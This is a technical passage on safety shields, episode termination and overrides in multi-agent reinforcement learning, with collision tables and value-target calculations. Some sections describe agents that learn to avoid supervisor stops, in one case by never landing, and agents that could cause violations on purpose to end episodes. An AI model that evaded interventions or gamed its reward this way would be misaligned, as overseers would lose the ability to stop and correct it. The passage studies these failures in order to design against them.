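Gadipudi and colleagues' own method has two parts. The first is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from executed actions. It never uses the critic to evaluate an action that isn't in the data, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of unsafe proposals. The policy learns to imitate the executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

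This leaves a gap, because the filter also keeps near-collisions out of the data. An agent that makes a small mistake without the filter may reach a state it has never experienced. The second part, distillation, fills the gap by teaching the policy what the filter would do there:

1. Take a stored state and move the agents close to an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it.
2. Let a simple goal-seeking controller propose a joint action, and compute the filter's correction.
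3. Train each agent's policy to reproduce its own part of the corrected action from its own observation.

No robot executes these actions, so training on them causes no collisions. About 40 per cent of the training states for distillation are of this kind. The rest are stored states, half of which have small random changes.

The next table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed. Each entry covers 300 episodes. Agents with local sensing observed only what was within 2.5 or 3 metres.

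| Robots | Agents / obstacles | New method, local sensing | New method, full observation | CBF-RL, local sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct velocity control | 1 / 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Direct velocity control | 3 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Direct velocity control | 3 / 4 | 0 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| With inertia | 1 / 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| With inertia | 3 / 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| With inertia | 3 / 4 | 0 | 8.3 | 44.0 |

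The local-sensing policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, though 600 of those involved only one agent. In the most crowded setting, agents with full observation hit obstacles while cutting through narrow gaps. The local-sensing agents waited instead, and 93 to 95 per cent of them reached their goals, compared with about 99 per cent under full observation. The two kinds of policy also used different network designs, so the extra information may not be the only cause of these differences. In a harder test with eight obstacles, a full-observation policy for three agents collided in 98 per cent of episodes.

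Gadipudi and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn to find out which one matters. They trained three agents with inertia among four obstacles, then ran the policies unchanged on 16 agents with two obstacles.

| Training | Collisions, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
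| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Learning from executed actions prevented most collisions in the familiar setting but none of the failures in the larger team. Most of the safety came from distillation, and adding it eliminated collisions in three-agent teams even for SAC. Reinforcement learning mainly helped more agents reach their goals. Doubling the weight on distillation cut collisions among 16 agents from 7.0 to 1.3 per cent without changing the share of goals reached.

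With random starting positions and goals, which are easier than the circle, the three-agent policies had no collisions in teams of up to eight. Collisions stayed below 1 per cent with up to 16 agents and reached 3.3 per cent with 20. With 20 agents, each agent needs 0.6 milliseconds to compute its action, compared with 16.9 for the central filter. Running all 20 policies on a single processor would still take 12 milliseconds, so the main gain is that each robot can compute its own action without collecting everyone's data.

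The researchers also flew three or five small quadrotors at a time without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and touched because the policy steered them together. An external camera system supplied the drones' positions, so the flights didn't test onboard sensors.

### What to test before a shield is removed or fails

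Training without collisions does not show whether the agents depend on the shield. In Gadipudi and colleagues' experiments, the shielded training runs recorded no collisions, but early in training the policies collided in almost every episode when tested without the shield. To measure this dependence, the designer has to switch off the shield in simulation and count the collisions.

Even if such a test runs for 300 episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 1 per cent. The test should include larger teams and more crowded maps than training did, since the IQL policy's collision rate rose from 8 to 100 per cent when the team grew.

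Measuring how far the policy exceeds the filter's limits can reveal problems before a crash. For robots with direct velocity control, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that an agent can't use up its safety margin if it never exceeds the limit by too much. With their settings, an agent may approach an obstacle up to 0.225 m/s faster than the filter would allow without using up the 7.5-centimetre margin. For two agents, each may exceed its own half of the limit by up to 0.3 m/s. The check needs no optimisation, so a designer can run it at every step of a test. For robots with inertia, the corresponding bound is too loose to be very useful at their control rate, so they count collisions instead.

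To prepare for an unplanned failure, the designer should also switch the shield off mid-episode, including just after an override, when the team is likely to be close to danger. Disabling one agent's shield at a time can also help, because an agent with right of way may rarely need correction, while a teammate that has learned to gamble like orange may depend on the shield at every encounter.

If the policies fail these tests, the team needs another way to respond when it loses its shield. Robots with backup policies can all brake as soon as they lose contact, if they are still in a recoverable state.

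## How does overriding one agent compare with ending the episode?

Ending the episode is the simplest response to an unsafe proposal because the designer needs no replacement action, no rule for choosing between blue and orange, and no check for cascades. But the team loses any reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

Ending an episode can mean stopping the robots and returning them to a starting position, or it can mean that the learning algorithm ignores later rewards. A designer can decide on each separately. In Wagener and colleagues' method, the algorithm treats the episode as over while the backup policy keeps steering the robot.

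### What each response does to the value target

Most algorithms learn an action's value by comparing their current estimate with a target, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state, γV(s′). Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step and the discount factor is 0.98. If it can continue indefinitely, every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 points. The table shows the target for a step where the monitor intervenes, assuming the agent still earns its point.

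| Response | Value target | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | r + γV(s′), after the executed action | 50 |
| Termination | r | 1 |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′) | 50 |
| Soft termination with δ = 0.25 | (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′)) | 37.5 |

After an override, the run continues from s′. Truncation gives the same target but stops data collection there. Algorithms commonly truncate an episode when it runs out of time, because a robot that is still driving could have gone on earning rewards. Termination sets the value of everything after the step to zero, so the agent loses 49 points, a penalty whose size the designer never chose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose 99.

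In soft termination, δ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the violation. The algorithm multiplies the reward and the next value by 1 − δ, as if the episode ended with probability δ.

Truncation needs a good estimate of V(s′). If the monitor stops every episode that reaches a certain state, the algorithm never observes what happens next, so its estimate for that state can only come from similar states. If the monitor ends the episode before the agent acts, the proposed action has no next state. The designer then has to simulate one, or execute a backup action and use the state it leads to.

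### From hard to soft termination

Researchers had long ended simulated walking episodes when the robot fell over, mainly to save time. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turned this practice into a general method for enforcing constraints. When an agent violates a constraint, it moves to an extra state that it can never leave and receives a termination reward rₑ. If the designer allows a limited amount of violation, the environment's state must also include the total violation so far.

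Sun and colleagues prove that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in this modified task is also the best policy that satisfies the constraint. A safe policy earns the same reward in both tasks, while an unsafe policy earns what it collected before the violation plus rₑ. In a 100-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, an unsafe policy collects at most 100 points before rₑ is added, and a safe policy earns at least 0. Any rₑ below −100 therefore makes every unsafe policy worse than every safe one.

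The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. If random disturbances can cause a violation under any policy, even a cautious agent will sometimes receive rₑ, and the size of rₑ then determines how much reward the agent gives up to reduce the risk.

Termination can also speed up learning because the agent doesn't have to explore what happens after a violation. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on this advantage for deterministic tasks in which an agent can never leave the unsafe region once it enters. If 400 of 1,000 states are unsafe, the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least 1.66 times as large without termination as with it.

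The drawback is that the agent sees few states beyond those near its starting point, which they call limited state visitation. To address this, they added a recurrent network, which summarises the agent's recent steps, to an existing learning algorithm. In a maze with lava, their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one, while the best of three other methods succeeded in 4 and 2. These comparisons change both the algorithm and the treatment of violations, but a test on three simulated walking robots isolated the effect of termination. Both the original algorithm and the recurrent version learned to walk with termination but not without it.

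Hard termination stopped working when the number of constraints grew. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on joint torques and foot contact forces. Policies trained with hard termination earned no reward. Once an agent is in a region where it violates some constraint, every episode ends immediately, so the agent never learns which actions lead out of that region.

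Their method, Constraints as Terminations, uses soft termination instead. For each constraint i, it computes

δᵢ = pᵢ × min(1, cᵢ/cᵢᵐᵃˣ),

and the largest δᵢ becomes δ. Here cᵢ is the size of the violation, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the designer allows. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 2 units, the recent maximum is 4 and pᵢ is 0.25, then δᵢ is 0.125. An agent whose future is worth 50 points loses 6.25 of them. Reducing the excess to 1 unit would halve the loss, so the agent has a reason to improve before it can meet the limit completely.

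Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for constraints the robot must never violate, such as hitting the ground with its knees. For other constraints, they raised pᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, the policies received an average reward of 682.9 over four training runs and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A method that penalises violations in the learning objective received a reward of 593.2 and exceeded a limit 8 per cent of the time. The robot carries on after a termination instead of being reset, and only the rewards in the learning data shrink.

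### Survival as an objective

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) works out what problem an agent solves when violations shrink its rewards in this way. The paper multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by a continuation probability α, which corresponds to 1 − δ. In its experiments, α = e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the strictness. The agent then maximises the reward it receives while it "survives", that is, until a violation triggers a termination in the model.

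This differs from keeping total violations within a budget. With λ = 1, an agent that has accumulated violations of size 5 retains only about 0.7 per cent of its later reward, so further violations barely reduce its total reward. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability can stay the same while total violations grow without limit. Their approach therefore suits limits that apply at each step, such as the load on a joint, better than quantities that add up, such as fuel.

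The method was used to train a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles. It matched a specialised method in how closely the humanoid's gait resembled human walking, and it reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the specialised method. It makes the trained policy less likely to propose unsafe actions but, unlike a shield, can't guarantee that each action is safe.

Soft termination also weakens ordinary penalties. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out that multiplying a negative reward by 1 − δ makes it smaller. If a robot would normally lose 2 points for using too much power, it loses only 1 when it also violates a constraint with δ = 0.5 at that step, and none when δ = 1. They avoid this by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high use. A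 designer who combined soft termination with a penalty for overrides would have the same problem, because the penalty would shrink when the agent had done something dangerous. Subtracting the penalty after the scaling would prevent this.

The running maximum cᵢᵐᵃˣ is another difficulty. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026), a simulated spacecraft must approach, grip and steady a piece of tumbling debris. Large violations in one phase raised the maximum so far that small but important violations in another hardly counted. The researchers split such constraints into a loose limit that always applied and a tight one that applied only during contact, each with its own maximum.

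A team could have the same problem if its agents shared one maximum. If one robot has recently exceeded a force limit by 40 newtons, a teammate that exceeds it by 2 gets a δ of only 0.0125 when pᵢ = 0.25. Separate maxima would avoid this. Each agent would also need its own δ, because using the team's largest δ would shrink every agent's reward when only one agent had violated the limit.

### A policy that avoided interventions at all costs

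Termination can strongly distort learning, as shown by an experiment that offered no reward for avoiding it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied robots that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. The method fine-tunes a policy that already has some skill. Each stop gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0, while a second term in the objective keeps the policy close to the original one.

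To test the effect of termination alone, Pronovost and colleagues set the reward for stops to zero on a simulated lunar lander. The policy had nothing new to learn, so it should have stayed the same. But when the algorithm marked stops as terminal, the policy still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that an agent can't collect any more reward after its episode ends, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective.

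They therefore use truncation, which changes the target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 if the supervisor stopped the robot and 0 otherwise. The penalty for a stop is then the one point the designer chose. Truncation also fits their theory, which assumes that fine-tuning leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. Marking stops as terminal would add transitions to a dead end that the real environment does not contain.

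Truncation does not help if the agent's only goal is to avoid being stopped. In another test, the supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy that learned only from the stops avoided them by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. The policy that also stayed close to its original behaviour landed successfully.

All of this evidence comes from single-agent settings. In a team, ending the episode would also cut off the future rewards of agents that had acted safely, but the lander experiments do not show how this would affect several policies learning at once.

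### Three agents and 100 steps

A calculation shows how much a team can lose in a single run. Three agents work for 100 steps and each earns 1 point per step, for a maximum of 300. At every step, the monitor flags each agent with probability 0.01, independently of the others. An agent on backup earns nothing for that step. If the episode ends instead, no agent earns anything from the flagged step onwards.

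With per-agent override, each agent earns its point 99 per cent of the time, and the expected return is 300 × 0.99 = 297. With team-wide backup, a step pays only if the monitor flags nobody, which has probability 0.99³ ≈ 0.970, so the expected return is about 291. With termination, step t pays only if there has been no flag up to and including that step. The expected number of paid steps is

0.970 + 0.970² + … + 0.970¹⁰⁰ ≈ 31,

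which gives a return of about 93. Only one run in 20 reaches the end.

The gap widens as the team grows, because any additional agent could end the episode by taking an unsafe action. The next table gives the expected share of the full return.

| Agents | Per-agent override | Team-wide backup | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 31% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 9% |

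The difference between the first two responses is small here because each override lasts only one step. If an agent instead needed ten steps to brake, wait and start moving again, it would work for an average of 99 steps between recoveries and earn 99/(99 + 10), or about 91 per cent, of the full return in the long run. Under team-wide backup, the team would work for about 33 steps between recoveries and earn about 77 per cent.

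Team-wide backup does better instead if the reward requires all three agents to be active, as when three robots carry a beam. Under per-agent override, each agent is active 91 per cent of the time, so all three are active at once about 75 per cent of the time. Team-wide backup still gives 77 per cent because the robots recover together. Under per-agent override, two robots keep moving while the third recovers, and the monitor may flag one of them before the third is ready. The team then has to wait through another recovery. With recoveries of 30 steps, all three are active 45 per cent of the time under per-agent override and 52 per cent under team-wide backup.

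The designer could prevent this by pausing the other two robots whenever one recovers, but that is equivalent to team-wide backup. Per-agent override has an advantage only if the other agents can do something useful while one recovers.

The calculation also assumes that flags are independent and that overriding one agent never makes another unsafe. If every override also forced one neighbour to brake for a step, per-agent override would earn about 294 instead of 297. Persistent flags can have a much larger effect, in favour of per-agent override. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, it often got about ten times as many robots to their goals as team-wide backup. Those simulations did not include termination, and the termination experiments by Sun, Chane-Sane, Pronovost and their respective colleagues each used a single agent. The table's ranking of termination therefore comes from the calculation.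 Testing it would require training the same team under all three responses, with the same monitor and number of training steps.

### What a short episode costs in training

When a flag ends an episode, a simulator can start a new one immediately, so the agents can collect as many steps of experience as before. The drop in return from 297 to 93 therefore doesn't mean that training takes three times as long. But the agents get most of their experience near the beginning of the task. In the three-agent example, the last ten steps make up 10 per cent of the data if episodes run to the end, and less than 2 per cent if the first flag ends them. If the team only gets its reward for delivering a crate at step 90, ending episodes at the first flag leaves about 7 per cent of them long enough for the team to learn that delivery earns the reward.

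Pronovost and colleagues' experiments with false alarms suggest how much this can matter. They made the supervisor stop the lander at random moments when nothing was wrong. When these stops occurred in 95 per cent of otherwise successful episodes, about the same proportion as in the three-agent example, the lander's success rate after training fell from 99 to 85 per cent. When they occurred in 99 per cent, it fell to 61 per cent. Missed alarms did far less damage, with a success rate of 95 per cent even when the supervisor overlooked 99 per cent of the steps that called for a stop. These runs used truncation, so the false alarms probably did harm by removing data about later states, not by adding a large hidden penalty.

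Designers can reduce the problem by starting some episodes in the middle of the task. A team must start from positions where all agents can still stay safe, or the episode will end straight away.

### When agents want the episode to end

Whether termination punishes an agent depends on what it would have earned otherwise. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and earns 50 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it needs n more steps before it can collect the 50 points, its future is worth

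−10 + 60 × 0.9ⁿ.

If an unsafe action ends the episode immediately, the robot loses only the 1 point for that step. When the robot is more than 18 steps from its target, this gives a higher return than continuing, so an agent that maximises its return will learn to cause a violation on purpose.

Sun and colleagues' termination reward removes this incentive if it is low enough. In this example, the worst future is worth −10, so a termination reward below −10 suffices. Alternatively, the designer can add a constant to every reward so that carrying on is never worse than stopping. This constant doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but Milosevic and colleagues show that it acts as an extra reward for surviving under survival-based objectives. Their humanoid, for example, earns 1 minus its muscular effort at each step, instead of only receiving a penalty for effort.

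If reaching the target also ends the episode, adding too large a constant creates the opposite problem, because the agent earns more by never arriving. With 7 points added to every reward, driving in circles forever would earn 60 points, while reaching the target would earn only 57.

In a team, one agent's violation can end the episode for everyone. Suppose the robot's target is 25 steps away, and a teammate with the same reward values is one step from collecting its 50 points. If the robot causes a violation, its own outcome improves from about −5.7 to −1, but its teammate's falls from 44 to −1. If the agents learn from separate rewards, nothing discourages the robot from causing the violation. A shared reward removes this conflict because the violation lowers the team's total by about 40 points.

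Even without such incentives, ending the episode gives agents misleading data. In the three-agent example, about two thirds of the terminations each agent experiences happen when the monitor has flagged only its teammates. The algorithm still records that the agent's own action led to the end of all reward. A per-agent override avoids this but creates other learning problems, including dependence on the shield.

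### A physical team has to stop somewhere

Real robots keep moving when an episode ends. In the braking example, car A would still hit the obstacle if the designer ended the episode without making the car brake.

Ending a physical run therefore requires a safe stop, which is a team-wide backup that doesn't return control to the learned policies. It is safe under the same conditions as any other backup, so the monitor must end the run while the team is still in a recoverable state. A safe stop may also involve continued movement. The vehicles in Vielmetti and colleagues' simulations, for example, would have to circle until someone took over.

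Restarting also takes time, and with real robots the lost time can matter more than the lost data. If each step lasts a second and someone needs two minutes to return three robots to their starting positions, a team that runs for about 32 seconds between flags spends almost four fifths of the experiment waiting.

### Removing only the agent that failed

A compromise is to end the episode for one agent and let the others continue. The removed agent gets the termination target r, while its teammates keep the usual target, which includes the next value. In the three-agent example, each agent would earn about 63 points before its removal or the end of the run, so the expected return would be about 188. This is twice the return with termination, but well below the 291 points with team-wide backup. In a quarter of the runs, no agent would be left at the end. If the task requires all three agents,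 removing one is no better than ending the episode for all of them.

With a shared reward, the designer also has to decide whether a removed agent gets credit for what the team achieves later. Suppose a robot holds a door open, breaks down and leaves the episode just before a teammate reaches the goal. With the termination target, the robot gets no credit for holding the door. The designer can instead keep the value of the team's next state in the robot's target, with the robot marked as absent. The robot then receives credit for the later success but takes no further actions.

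The remaining agents need to be able to detect that their teammate is gone. If their policies were trained without removals, they may fail to take over its work, as happened in the button task. Training episodes should therefore include some removals, and the critic needs an input that distinguishes an absent agent from one that is standing still.

A removed robot usually remains in the environment as an obstacle, so the shield must still include it in safety checks, and it must end up in a position that its neighbours' plans account for. If other robots were relying on it to do something, such as stand on a pressure plate, removing it may make their positions unsafe even if it has stopped safely itself.

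### Restarting a team of language models

Correcting one agent may also come too late to undo the effects of what it has already told the others. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) had two language models identify a suspect by exchanging clues. A monitor looked for signs of uncertainty in the models' output and restarted the game when it predicted failure. Allowing one restart per agent raised the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

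With one of the models, the researchers also tried resetting only the step of the agent that had triggered the monitor. The success rate was 56.6 per cent, compared with 59.8 per cent without intervention and 70.1 per cent with a restart. A likely reason for the lower rate is that false information remained in the shared conversation. In a sample of 50 alarms from another model, 48 per cent involved agents sharing incorrect information. Restarting gave the team another attempt but made the game longer, whereas ending an episode early in reinforcement learning forfeits the remaining reward. Restarting was possible only because nothing irreversible had happened before the final accusation.

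### When ending the run is the right response

A robot team should end its run if the shield has no safe replacement action. This can happen when a new obstacle appears inside the braking distance, or when one agent has no speed that keeps it clear of two others. In training, it is reasonable to label such an episode as terminated if the agents' own choices led to this situation, because their prospects have become much worse.

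Another reason to end the episode is evidence that the safety model is wrong. If the model overestimates how well the brakes work, every simulated stop is too optimistic, including those the shield uses to decide which agents to override and which may carry on. A designer can compare each predicted next state with the observed one and end the run when the difference exceeds the margin built into the shield. The safe stop then needs extra room because it depends on the same brakes.

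Many flags at once can be a sign of a common cause. In the three-agent example, if flags were independent, the monitor would flag two or more agents in the same step about three times in 10,000 steps. If this happens repeatedly within one run, the flags are probably not independent, and the cause may be a failed sensor or a change in the environment. Crowding, such as several robots meeting at a junction, can produce the same pattern without any fault, so the designer needs to know how often crowding occurs in normal operation. Even when crowding is the cause, a run with most of the team on backup most of the time produces little useful work or data about the learned policies.

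A faulty agent that no longer carries out overrides is a reason to end the episode, because its neighbours' safety checks assume that it will brake when told to. If it has already stopped safely, removing only that agent may be enough. An agent that keeps proposing the same unsafe action but obeys the shield is less urgent, because the team can continue safely, although the agent may contribute nothing.

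The reason for ending a run should determine how the algorithm labels the last step. If a sensor failure or a false alarm from the monitor ends the run, the agents' actions did not cause the stop. Labeling the step as a truncation keeps the value of the state they had reached, provided the recorded state is reliable. If the step were labeled as a termination, the agents would learn to avoid whatever they were doing when the run stopped.
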